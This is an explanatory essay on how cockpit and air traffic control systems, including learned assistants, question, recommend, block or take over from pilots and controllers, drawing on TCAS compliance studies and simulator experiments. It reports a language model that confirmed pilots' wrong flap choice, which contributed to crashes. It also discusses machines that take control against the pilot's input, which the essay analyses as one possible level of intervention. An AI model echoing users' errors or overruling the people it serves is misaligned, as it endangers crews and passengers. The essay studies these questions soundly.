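# When an AI system questions or overrules pilots and air traffic controllers

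## The people, the machines and the ways a machine can intervene

Much of the equipment in airline cockpits and air traffic control rooms monitors the same situation as the pilots and controllers, and its output sometimes conflicts with their decisions. A collision-avoidance computer may instruct a crew to descend just after a controller has told them to climb. Another system may calculate that the plane needs more runway to land than is available. Until recently, almost all such equipment followed fixed rules, and each device guarded against one danger. Developers are now flying and deploying systems that learn from data, and some of these may eventually monitor a whole flight and raise concerns without being asked. Whether that makes flying safer depends on how pilots and controllers respond to those concerns, and on how far the system can intervene when they reject them.

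### The crew, the controller and the clearance

A standard airline crew has two pilots. The captain commands the aircraft and is legally responsible for its safety, and the first officer is second in command. On each flight, whatever their rank, one is the pilot flying, who steers the aircraft or manages the autopilot, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who checks the flight path and the instruments and usually handles the radio. Crews normally swap these jobs from one flight to the next, so the captain often monitors while the first officer flies. They can also reassign the jobs under pressure. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, give the example of a captain who hands the first officer both the flying and the radio when a checklist or a change of destination needs attention.

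A controller on the ground keeps aircraft a set distance apart by issuing clearances. A clearance authorises a crew to take an action, such as climbing to 37,000 feet, and the crew repeats it back and then follows it. A crew can refuse a clearance it cannot fly safely and can depart from one in an emergency. Traffic managers plan how many aircraft pass through a stretch of airspace, and by which routes.

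Crew resource management (CRM) trains flight crews to work as a team. Shively and colleagues trace it to the late 1960s and 1970s, when jet engines and better avionics had cut mechanical failures so far that most new accidents involved the crew's conduct. CRM covers communication, leadership, monitoring and speaking up. In one drill, a pilot states an intended action aloud before taking it, a colleague verifies it, and both watch the result. This leaves a short gap between intention and action, when a person or a machine can object with the least disruption.

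Speaking up is harder across a steep authority gradient, which is a large difference in perceived power between team members. *Authority Gradients*, an article from the aviation safety library SKYbrary, describes a first officer who hears an overbearing captain misunderstand an altitude clearance and hesitates to correct him. A very flat gradient also causes problems, because it slows decisions and blurs roles. According to the article, a steep gradient may suit a crisis that needs immediate action, while a shallow one suits a problem that nobody yet understands.

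Air Florida Flight 90 is the standard example. On 13 January 1982 the Boeing 737 took off from Washington National Airport in snow. The crew had left the engine anti-ice system off, and ice had blocked the probes that fed the main thrust gauges, so the gauges showed take-off thrust while the engines produced much less. During the take-off roll the first officer, who was flying, saw that the readings were inconsistent and said something was "not right". The captain said it was right, and the first officer objected once more before conceding that "maybe it is". The aircraft barely climbed, struck the 14th Street Bridge and fell into the Potomac River. Seventy-eight people died, four of them on the bridge. Later that year, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that one of the causes was the captain's failure to abandon the take-off when the first officer drew his attention to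 the readings.

A machine would not have softened the message out of deference. But the captain heard the objection and dismissed it, and might have dismissed a machine's objection too. A machine also has no rank, so its place on the authority gradient depends on the airline's procedures and on what pilots have learned to expect from it.

### Alerts, advisory tools and learned assistants

Rule-based alerts compare measurements with fixed thresholds and sound when a value crosses one. Terrain warnings and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) work this way. TCAS detects a collision risk and tells pilots how to avoid it vertically. An engineer can trace any alert to the rule that produced it. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) names TCAS II version 7.1 and the newer ACAS Xa/Xo as the only airborne collision avoidance systems that Europe mandates. ACAS X fits the category slightly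 less well because it takes its advisories from a table that engineers computed in advance from a probabilistic model of aircraft motion, but it does not learn in service.

Advisory tools propose solutions to a problem the user already has, such as a route around a storm or a way to separate two converging flights. The user can pick one or ignore them all, and usually has minutes to decide. The term covers any tool that does this job, whether or not it uses machine learning.

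Learned assistants use models trained on data and have a much wider range. In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) connected a large language model to the X-Plane flight simulator and fed it live flight data, weather and the aircraft's documentation so that it could advise a pilot during an emergency. An assistant becomes an AI teammate when it follows the same task as the crew or controller and can speak or act without a request. A learned assistant's wide range is also a weakness, because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit and identified two faults to correct. The agents left out steps across repeated runs of a task, and they acted on general aviation knowledge where the aircraft's own handbook required something else. A pilot who receives a warning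 from such a system cannot easily tell whether either fault caused it.

Most of the evidence on how people in aviation handle disagreement with machines comes from TCAS and other rule-based alerts, so it applies only partly to learned assistants. Pilots have good reasons to act at once on a device with one narrow job and published rules, but those reasons may not apply to a language model.

TCAS alerts the crew in two steps, first with a traffic advisory and then with a resolution advisory (RA). It sends radio interrogations to nearby aircraft and uses their transponders' replies to track each one and estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest, which is roughly their distance divided by their closing speed. FAA slides on the system put the threshold at 20 to 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 15 to 35 seconds for an RA. Two airliners closing head-on at 900 knots cover a quarter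 of a nautical mile each second, so at the longest settings the traffic advisory comes when they are 12 miles apart and the RA 13 seconds later, at 8.75 miles. For the traffic advisory, a voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and an amber circle appears on the display. This helps the crew find the other aircraft and get ready, but they must not manoeuvre in response to it. The RA is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. According to an FAA booklet hosted by SKYbrary, the computer looks for a manoeuvre that gives enough vertical distance while disturbing the flight path as little as possible, and the cockpit display marks the vertical speeds to fly in green and those to avoid in red. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate by data link so that one crew climbs while the other descends. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* gives the intended vertical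 gap as 300 to 700 feet, which is less than a controller would normally require but enough to avoid a collision. The RA ends with the call "Clear of conflict".

UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* explains that terrain and wind shear warnings take precedence over TCAS. While one of these warnings is active, TCAS gives no voice alerts and stops issuing RAs. Designers fixed this ranking in advance. A learned assistant that covers many dangers at once would need a comparable ranking that also includes the crew.

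### Question, recommend, block, take over

A machine that disagrees with a human can intervene with four degrees of force. The mildest is a question, which prompts the human to review a doubtful decision. A recommendation is stronger because it also offers an alternative. Both are challenges, meaning messages that a human's decision or action looks wrong, and both leave the final decision to the human.

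A block cancels the human's input. Airbus fly-by-wire airliners do this in normal operation, when the flight computers limit the bank angle to 67 degrees however far the pilot pushes the sidestick. A takeover is an action the machine takes against, or without, the human's current input. For example, the stick pusher on some airliners drives the control column forward as the wing nears a stall. In both cases the machine overrides the pilot. A pilot who disconnects an autopilot also overrides the machine, so the word "override" is unclear unless the text states who overrides whom.

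How strongly a machine intervenes depends on procedure as well as mechanical force. In most aircraft, an RA is mechanically a recommendation, because the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre and can decline. Procedure makes it much stronger. Flight Safety Foundation quotes FAA guidance that calls for an immediate and correct response. Under that guidance, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation." Two machines could therefore display the same words in the same colour under procedures that allow the human very different responses.

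Two invented cases make the four interventions easier to compare. In the first, an airliner is a little over a minute from touchdown on a wet runway with a 10-knot tailwind, and the captain is flying. The crew calculated earlier, from an older wind report, that the runway was long enough. The assistant repeats the calculation with the current wind and finds that the runway is too short.

Braking distance is roughly *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed over the ground and *a* is the deceleration. A tailwind raises *v*, and water on the runway lowers *a*. With a 10-knot tailwind, an aircraft that touches down at an airspeed of 140 knots moves over the ground at 150, which lengthens the braking distance by about 15 per cent before the effect of the water is included. The remedy is a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing, climbs away and tries again, using some extra time and fuel. But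 the assistant could be wrong, since it has to estimate how well the tyres will grip.

*Authority Gradients* lists real examples of this situation. In 2017 an Airbus A320 landed late on a wet runway at Sylt, Germany, with a significant tailwind, and stopped on grass 80 metres past the end. In 2020 a Boeing 737 with a tailwind touched down about halfway along a wet 2,700-metre runway at Calicut, India, left the end at 85 knots and broke into three pieces. Airbus already offers a rule-based system that makes this kind of calculation and warns pilots when the runway is too short. An assistant based on machine learning would cover a wider range of situations and might also explain its warnings.

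In the second case, a controller is about to clear an airliner to climb from 33,000 to 37,000 feet. The assistant predicts that the airliner will pass too close to another aircraft crossing at 35,000 feet. The usual minimum separation in such airspace is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Several minutes remain before the two aircraft would be too close. The prediction depends on how fast the airliner climbs, which varies with its weight and the crew's settings. The controller may also have a plan that the assistant has no data on, such as turning the other aircraft first.

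| Intervention | Wet runway | Climb clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Shows the new wind and asks the crew to check the landing distance | Highlights the crossing aircraft and asks the controller to check |
| Recommend | Advises a go-around | Proposes a climb to 34,000 feet until the other aircraft has passed |
| Block | Rejects the inputs that continue the descent | Holds back a clearance typed for transmission by data link |
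| Take over | Adds thrust and flies the go-around | Sends its own instruction to one of the aircraft |

Blocking an action is difficult in both cases. If a machine stops an aircraft's descent just short of the runway, the aircraft still has to be flown somewhere, so the block soon becomes a takeover. In the control room, most clearances are still given by voice, and a machine can't block them unless it sits between the controller's microphone and the aircraft. Otherwise, it could only warn the controller or contact the crew itself. If the people and the machine all get it wrong, TCAS is still there as a last resort in the controller's case, but the landing crew has only the brakes and any space beyond the end of the runway.

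### What flies and what is in service in late 2026

Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School together ran the cockpit trial closest to these cases. Stanford's account, *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, describes an iPad assistant that searches manuals and checklists and returns guidance within seconds. Twenty-four pilots, whom FlightGlobal identifies as students at the school, flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. The team wanted to measure the pilots' workload, decision-making and diagnosis of ambiguous failures. It was still analysing the results in January 2026, and no paper reporting them seems to have appeared by mid-November.

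Even good results would provide little evidence about disagreement. The pilot starts the exchange by consulting the assistant about a warning light, and has made no decision for the assistant to challenge. But a member of the test team told Stanford that the flights helped him understand what information pilots trusted and what they asked next under pressure, which does bear on disagreement. The team now has a version that talks to pilots and can process images, which makes it more like a teammate.

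Merlin, a Boston company, has taken automation much further. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a test flight in a Cessna Caravan labelled "experimental", on which the Merlin Pilot system interpreted spoken instructions from a mock controller, answered by radio and flew the aircraft to touchdown. The test pilot had to say "Authorize" before one turn, so a machine that does nearly all the flying can still have less power to overrule a pilot than a stick pusher does.

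The evidence of Merlin's progress towards approval comes largely from the company itself. Merlin (2026) announced in August that its flight control computer and automated communication system had passed a certification stage with New Zealand's regulator, which works in coordination with the FAA. The stage confirms that the company has tested the software against its requirements. Merlin and the regulator have also agreed what evidence would show that the language processing is safe, but the regulator has not yet accepted that evidence. Military work may move faster. *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations* (Ryan, 2026) reports a planned demonstration of uncrewed medical evacuation in Morocco, in which the system would have no pilot on board to disagree with.

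Air traffic control already uses AI every day, but not to separate aircraft. The FAA's SMART system combines about 200 streams of data on weather, traffic and staffing to predict congestion and propose routes and departure times. The agency's summary, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the system as a planning layer that leaves responsibility for separation with controllers. "The machine never makes a decision," the head of the company that builds it said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026).

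The rollout of SMART has been quick. In mid-September Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy: AI Will Assist, Not Replace, Air Traffic Controllers*). SMART went live around Washington on 21 September, and on 10 November the FAA announced its extension to all 22 en route control centres. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* notes that more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency in October to suspend the initial rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight, and that the November announcement did not address their questions on testing and training. The controllers' union told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool (*Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, 2026).

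FAA specialists in Washington forward SMART's recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia, which sends them to individual facilities. AVweb reports that local management then decides whether to use them, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that local controllers decide. The difference would matter if a controller thought a recommendation was wrong and a manager had already accepted it. Delta Air Lines told the newspaper that Atlanta-area facilities had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. That rate is high, but Delta gains from the reroutes, other staff had already filtered the recommendations, and the figure does not show whether the eight refusals were right.

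As of mid-November 2026, no learned system appears to have approval to overrule an airline crew or a controller. SMART makes recommendations, the Stanford assistant answers questions, and Merlin is still working towards certification of its system. These examples don't prove that no such approval exists, because regulators approve equipment item by item and a narrow approval could attract little notice. EASA, the European regulator, already classifies AI on a scale from assistance to advanced automation. The machines known to override pilots in airline service, such as the stick pusher and the Airbus bank limit, follow fixed rules.

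## How pilots and controllers respond when a machine disagrees

There is a long record of how crews respond to TCAS instructions to change their flight path. Procedure requires crews to obey, so compliance should be among the highest for any cockpit alert. The evidence on controllers comes from small simulator experiments in which they could refuse a tool's advice without consequence. Assistants based on machine learning have an even shorter history, and much of what follows about them rests on one experiment with 23 pilots.

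### What aircraft did after a TCAS advisory

When TCAS issues an RA, the aircraft's transponder also reports it to radar stations on the ground. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used these reports to compare each RA with what the aircraft did next. The study, for EUROCONTROL, covered 12 months and more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. RAs are rare. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article on the study's first edition, gives a rate of one for every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every nine years.

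The researchers set aside RAs that lasted less than eight seconds, which left 1,176. They could not score 144 of these because the radar message omits the vertical speed limit that the pilot had to respect. They classified the other 1,032 by what the aircraft was doing eight seconds after the RA. In 38 per cent of cases it had reached the required vertical speed ("followed"), and in 24 per cent the change was too weak ("not followed"). In 34 per cent the aircraft was moving vertically in the wrong direction ("opposite"), and in 4 per cent it had overshot the required speed ("excessive").

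Even a pilot who responds exactly as the international standard assumes would just miss the eight-second deadline. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, assumes that a pilot reacts within five seconds and then changes vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, or about 8 feet per second every second. An aircraft in level flight that receives an RA to descend at 1,500 feet per minute has to reach a descent rate of 25 feet per second, which takes 3.1 seconds after the pilot reacts, for a total of 8.1 seconds. Radar delay gives pilots some extra time, since an RA can begin up to three or four seconds before the ground station registers it.

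The same arithmetic applies to the "opposite" responses, which are the most dangerous kind. Of these 348 responses, 315 came after an instruction to level off. TCAS typically gives this instruction to an aircraft that is climbing or descending fast towards its cleared altitude while another aircraft occupies the next level. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute would still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute after five seconds of reaction time and three seconds of levelling off. A snapshot at that moment would show a climb even though the pilot is doing what the RA requires.

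After the first edition drew comments, Michalski and Drozdowski added a second scoring method that allows for reaction time, the limit on acceleration and the aircraft's vertical speed when the RA began. A summary on SKYbrary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, compares the two methods on the same RAs. At eight seconds, the original method classes 38 per cent of them as followed and 34 per cent as opposite, while the new method classes 55 per cent as followed and 1 per cent as opposite. EUROCONTROL has left open which method is better, because the answer may require data recorded on board.

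IFALPA and IFATCA, the international associations of pilots and controllers, had already publicised the higher figure to their members. Their *TCAS Needs Your Help!* reported that 34 per cent of RAs had led to a manoeuvre in the opposite direction and called the trend alarming. That figure depends too much on the scoring method to be strong evidence. The evidence for low overall compliance is stronger, because the two methods nearly agree at 12 seconds, with 55 and 54 per cent of RAs followed.

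The original method gives these results at the three times the researchers checked:

| Time after the RA | All types: followed | All types: opposite | Climb: followed | Descend: followed | Level off: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 38% | 34% | 22% | 25% | 43% |
| 12 seconds | 55% | 17% | 21% | 31% | 63% |
| 16 seconds | 58% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 64% |

Most of the improvement comes from the level-off instructions, which would make sense if many pilots were still slowing their climb or descent at eight seconds. Responses to climb and descend RAs stay poor, and a slow start cannot explain that. Under ICAO's assumptions, even an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute can be climbing at the same rate about 11 seconds after the RA. But each row of the table covers fewer RAs than the one above, because it leaves out those that have ended. Only 42 climb RAs lasted 16 seconds.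 A pilot who climbs promptly probably ends the conflict sooner, so poor responses may be overrepresented among the long RAs.

Sometimes the first RA does not create enough vertical separation, and TCAS then strengthens or reverses it. Pilots responded too weakly or in the wrong direction to more than half of these second instructions. There were only about 30 of them in the year, but they come when the first manoeuvre has failed and little time remains. Airline crews generally complied better than business, cargo and military crews, while the type of aircraft made little difference. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed farther apart vertically when pilots followed the RA correctly, so the poor responses reduced the safety margin.

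Radar cannot show why a pilot responded badly to an RA. A pilot who climbed too weakly may have thought the RA was wrong, been startled, or believed a gentle climb was enough. Only the first of these is disagreement with the machine.

### What pilots gave as their reasons

EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots to learn why they do not always follow resolution advisories (RAs). *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) reports 3,800 responses from 90 countries to this voluntary online survey, which the airline association IATA supported. About 36 per cent of the pilots had received at least one RA in the previous five years, and 15 per cent of those pilots said there was one they had not followed. Allowing for pilots who had received several RAs, EUROCONTROL estimated that crews do not follow about 11 per cent of RAs. A similarly titled EUROCONTROL infographic, *TCAS RA Not Followed*, mistakenly gives the share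 of pilots as "15% of RAs", which is probably how the error spread.

Even 11 per cent is far below the radar figure. Some pilots will have forgotten an RA or preferred not to report one, but the gap probably owes more to how each source defines following an RA. A pilot who climbed at two-thirds of the required speed would report in a survey that he had followed the RA, but the radar study would count his response as too weak. EUROCONTROL cites older data from 2011, when 35 per cent of responses in en-route airspace failed to conform. Pilots flew at the wrong vertical speed in 21 per cent of all responses, did not react in 11 per cent and flew in the opposite direction in 3 per cent. Without the wrong speeds, the rate falls to 14 per cent, close to what the pilots reported.

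*TCAS RA Survey*, SKYbrary's account of the results, gives the most common reason for not following a resolution advisory (RA) as the pilot having the other aircraft in sight, which accounted for 45 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent the RA ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11 per cent the aircraft was too near the ground. EUROCONTROL judged that about 38 per cent of all the cases might be legitimate. ICAO lets pilots disregard an RA that would endanger the aircraft, for instance by flying it into terrain or beyond its performance limits. EUROCONTROL also accepted cases where the RA was very short, false or caused by traffic on a closely spaced parallel runway. Seeing the other aircraft is not a valid reason, and it accounts for more than 70 per cent of the remaining cases. If crews do not follow 11 per cent of all RAs, then they disregard about one RA in twenty because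 the pilot can see the other aircraft.

A pilot who sees the other aircraft and judges that they won't collide can feel justified in ignoring a TCAS resolution advisory (RA). But IFALPA warned, in comments reported by FlightGlobal, that the aircraft in the window may not be the one on the display. The other crew is also responding to its own instructions. On 20 November 2011, a controller who had trouble reading altitude labels cleared a Finnair Boeing 757 to descend towards a Thomas Cook 757. The Finnair crew received an RA to climb but continued down, and reported that they had the other aircraft in sight throughout. The Thomas Cook crew had obeyed their RA to descend, and TCAS then had to change it to a climb.

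The survey and the radar study seem to have recorded different behaviour. In the survey, 46 per cent of the resolution advisories (RAs) that pilots said they had not followed occurred below 3,000 feet, mostly with the traffic in view. In the radar data, only about 3 per cent of RAs that required a change of vertical speed occurred that low, and responses were poor at every height. Above 29,000 feet, where pilots are less likely to have seen the other aircraft in time, 20 of the 28 pilots told to climb responded too weakly. Deliberate refusal may therefore occur mostly near airports, while the failures higher up look more like hesitant or gentle flying. The comparison is rough because one sample was worldwide and the other European.

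Some crews followed another person's instruction instead of the machine's. In June 2011 a controller's error put a Hahn Air business jet and a Germanwings A319 on conflicting tracks over Switzerland. The Hahn Air crew received a resolution advisory to climb but followed the controller's clearance to descend, against their company's procedures. The aircraft passed 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically. Both Hahn Air pilots were experienced and held management posts, and investigators could not explain their decision.

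Pilots would probably also trust direct evidence over a learned assistant's advice. In the wet-runway case, the captain can see the runway, and it may look long enough, but the assistant objects because of its estimate of tyre grip, which nobody can see. Some pilots still follow what they see instead of TCAS, even though procedure tells them not to.

### Controllers who refused their own solutions

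A controller may reject a machine's advice without thinking it is wrong, because there are usually several safe ways to separate two converging aircraft and controllers prefer some to others. Researchers use the term strategic conformance for how closely a machine's solution matches the way the individual controller would have solved the problem.

In a project called MUFASA, published in 2014, Hilburn, Westin and Borst tested how 16 controllers responded to their own solutions when these were presented as a machine's advice. They recorded how each controller resolved a set of conflicts, then replayed the conflicts with the traffic disguised so that nobody would recognise it. Westin, Borst and colleagues write in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that controllers accepted their own solutions more often than other advice, agreed with them more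 and responded to them faster. Yet the controllers rejected 25 per cent of their own solutions, believing that a machine had produced them.

That looks like prejudice against automation, but the rejections might have had other causes. In a follow-up presented in December 2015, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, the same three researchers, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, tested whether they came from bias against the source, an unclear display or the controllers' own inconsistency. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, nine of them trainees about to start on-the-job training. Each resolved the same conflict between two aircraft crossing at right angles four times, with other scenarios in between to disguise the repetition. About two weeks later they faced the conflict again, with advice based either on their own earlier solutions or on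 a colleague's different one.

Only the five experienced controllers took part in the comparison of sources. Before each run, the researchers told them that the advice came from either a controller or automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so acceptance rates could not show a difference between the two sources. A technical fault also destroyed some of one participant's data, so most of the other measures are based on four people. In questionnaires, the participants rated the "human" solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical. This may reflect a bias in opinion, but five people are too few to show whether it would change what controllers do.

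Some participants also admitted accepting advice they disagreed with, and the researchers suspected a strategy of accepting every advisory. The instructions may have encouraged this. Controllers knew from them that every advisory would resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, so accepting one was always safe.

The trainees, who tested the two displays, were more selective. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a gap that could easily be chance. The display made no difference to acceptance, but trainees said the richer one made the reasoning behind a solution easier to understand.

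Inconsistency is the most likely explanation for the original rejections. Ten of the 14 participants solved the conflict the same way all four times under at least one definition of "the same way", but the researchers found four reasonable definitions. For example, a controller might turn aircraft A right so that it passes behind B, and on another occasion turn B so that it passes in front of A. B crosses first both times, but the controller turns a different aircraft and gives a different instruction. A replay that copied one feature of a controller's style could leave out the one that mattered to him. A solution that suited a controller one day also might not suit him on another.

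Trainees may be an imperfect guide to how professional controllers respond when a machine disagrees. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) cites work suggesting that experienced controllers are more consistent than newer ones. It also describes students who chose altitude changes 72 per cent of the time after three hours of instruction. They differed so much from professionals that the reviewers doubt the value of such samples.

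The 25 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often controllers distrust machines. It is more useful as a warning to designers against counting rejections as disagreements, since a controller can reject advice that he would have given himself a week earlier.

### Advice from a learning system, with and without reasons

A later project, MAHALO, used machine learning to generate the advice and varied how much of the reasoning controllers could see. Westin and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller worked through 18 runs in which a simulated assistant handled routine traffic, detected a conflict between two aircraft and proposed a new heading for one of them. The runs combined three kinds of advice with three levels of transparency, in two traffic scenarios.

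"Personal" advice copied the individual controller's habits. The researchers had planned to generate it with machine learning, but each controller had supplied too few examples to train a stable model, so they built it by hand from patterns in the recordings. "Group" advice came from a model trained on the participants' pooled solutions. "Optimal" advice came from a model that used no controller data and learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with little detour. At the lowest level of transparency, the display showed only the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the highest added a written explanation that included how far apart the aircraft would pass.

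Controllers did not consistently favor personal advice. In the scenario with tracks crossing at 68 degrees, controllers in Italy liked the optimal advice best and altered it least. Their final separation differed from the proposed one by an average of 0.54 nautical miles with optimal advice and 1.62 with personal advice. Swedish controllers with the same traffic altered personal advice least, by 0.70 nautical miles, and optimal advice most, by 2.02, though the differences between pairs of conditions were not statistically significant. In the second Swedish scenario, controllers agreed clearly more with personal and group advice than with optimal advice.

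Westin and colleagues report significance tests without standardised effect sizes, but we can roughly calculate partial eta squared from their F statistics. Here, it is the share of variation in agreement that the kind of advice explains once the other measured factors are set aside. It is about 0.34 in the first Italian scenario and 0.61 in the second Swedish one. Both effects are large, but they favour different kinds of advice.

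Separation margins are a plausible reason. The optimal model used in Italy aimed for about 7 nautical miles between the aircraft and gave its advice 20 seconds into the scenario. The Swedish version aimed for more than 10 and waited at least 96 seconds, later than most of the controllers would have acted. Controllers tended to respond better when the recommended margin was close to their usual one. In the second Italian scenario, with full explanations, the half of the group whose habits were closest to the advice typically left the separation unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

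The comparison between the two halves involved up to 84 tests (seven measures, three levels of transparency, and four combinations of country and scenario). Eleven were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about four. Ten of the eleven favoured the controllers whose margins were closer to the advice, so the overall pattern is probably real, but the individual results are unreliable.

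Greater transparency had no significant overall effect on anything the researchers measured, including acceptance, agreement, workload and response time, though the sample was so small that they could have missed a modest effect. In the second Italian scenario, however, agreement with group advice rose as the display showed more, while agreement with personal and optimal advice fell. The researchers had expected explanations to make controllers more favourable throughout, but the data tended in the opposite direction. They suggest that controllers who can see the intended separation can compare it with their own preference and notice the difference.

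An explanation may be useful even if it leads people to reject more advice. A controller who sees that the advice calls for a 10-mile separation may reject it because it wastes airspace, but might have accepted the advice without understanding it if the display had hidden the number. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that designers should use transparency to improve understanding and should not expect it to raise acceptance.

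### Accepting a machine that is wrong

Poor compliance is a problem when the machine is right. Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people accept a machine's output without enough checking, or miss a problem because the machine did not report it. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues established the idea in aviation in the 1990s, using systems that followed fixed rules.

In an experiment published in 1998, airline pilots used to automated cockpits flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots missed failures that their instruments showed but the automation did not announce. When a false warning reported an engine fire that no other indication supported, they shut the engine down. Some later remembered supporting signs that had not appeared. Telling some pilots beforehand that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference.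 But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

A second experiment, published in 1999, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems for them. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People without it did better at the monitoring task, because those who had it missed events it failed to report and followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants were not professional pilots, so the size of the effect may not carry over to airline crews, though its direction matches what the professionals had done.

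These results seem to conflict with the TCAS record, in which many pilots failed to follow instructions from a usually reliable machine. One difference is how easily the pilots could check the warning. Pilots can often see the traffic that TCAS warns about through the window, which gives them a vivid reason to doubt the RA. They can't see an engine fire from the cockpit, so to doubt the warning they have to notice that several other indications are absent. People may trust a machine unless the evidence against it is already in front of them.

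Language models add another source of error because they can give confident-sounding answers to almost any question. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested one in 2025 with 23 volunteers, most of them private pilots and some with commercial or airline licences. The volunteers flew a simulated Beech G36, a light single-engine aircraft, out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. The aircraft was at its maximum weight and the air was 39°C, so it could barely climb. The control group could question Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024, by voice or text. The researchers had connected the model to aircraft manuals and other aviation material.

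The second group had LISA, an assistant the researchers had designed. It combines rules with machine learning, compares the state of the flight with past accidents and issues short warnings without being asked. LISA fits the definition of an AI teammate, unlike the language model in this set-up, which responded only when a pilot consulted it.

In the first scenario the engine delivered only part of its power, and the correct response was to abandon the take-off. The only sign was a tachometer reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. Every pilot in the control group took off and crashed, while 80 per cent of those with LISA avoided the accident. In the second scenario the engine worked normally, and pilots had to choose the safer runway, set the flaps correctly and climb to 14,500 feet. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with 36 per cent of the control group.

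The language model contributed to two of the crashes. Nine of the 11 control pilots had stopped using it after the first scenario. The other two asked about flaps for the second take-off, and it recommended extending them slightly. That is right for most training aircraft, but this one's handbook calls for flaps up in those conditions. Both pilots crashed. The advice made the aircraft climb less well, but it can't fully explain the crashes, since the reported percentages imply that five of the nine pilots who did not ask also crashed.

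Most of these pilots already assumed that some flap would help, so the model's answer confirmed their mistake rather than changing a correct decision. An answer based on the handbook would have contradicted them. This kind of agreement is harder to guard against than a false alarm, because a pilot who hears his own opinion repeated has no reason to look anything up.

LISA did contradict people. The wind favoured runway 09, which leads uphill towards a canyon, and LISA warned of the danger before take-off. That is very close to a challenge, because the pilot had already planned the flight. Arnold and colleagues report who crashed, but not how many pilots changed their plans after a particular warning. One new pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice and afterwards blamed it for failing to prevent the accidents.

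The benefit of speaking up unasked is also hard to separate from the other differences between LISA and the language model. LISA received live data from the simulator, including engine speed, and its makers had designed it around past accidents similar to those in the test. The language model had no live data and responded only when asked. The test used a consumer flight simulator with one pilot and no autopilot, and nobody reported how pilots would have reacted to a false alarm from LISA. The results support further testing of proactive warnings, but they provide little evidence about how a two-pilot airline crew would respond when the captain has already made a decision.

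### From advice to a challenge

Most of these experiments gave people advice before they had solved the problem. A challenge comes after a person has decided, and experiments outside aviation suggest that the order matters. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with help from an AI tool. Some saw the tool's findings at the start, and others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

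If pilots and controllers behave like the radiologists, acceptance rates from experiments in which a machine gives advice will overstate how often they accept its challenges. Committing to a decision early would protect them from some wrong advice, but it would also make them resist correct objections. Radiologists reading X-rays have no aircraft to fly and no colleague listening, so we can only guess how strong the effect would be in a cockpit. The second pilot could weaken it by siding with the machine, or a captain could resist more because the first officer heard the objection.

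Strategic conformance may matter less for a question than for a recommendation. In the climb-clearance case, an assistant that only highlights the crossing aircraft proposes no solution, so the controller can check the prediction and then separate the aircraft in his own way. An assistant that proposes 34,000 feet must be right about the danger, and its proposal must also fit his plan for the sector. If he rejects the proposal, an observer cannot tell whether he doubted the danger or objected to the altitude. MUFASA and MAHALO measured reactions to solutions, so they apply more directly to recommendations.

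The TCAS findings apply best where time is short and a rule requires immediate action. If pilots have two minutes to discuss a challenge, they can check it, which should reduce both clumsy responses and blind acceptance, but they also have time to persuade themselves to return to their original plan.

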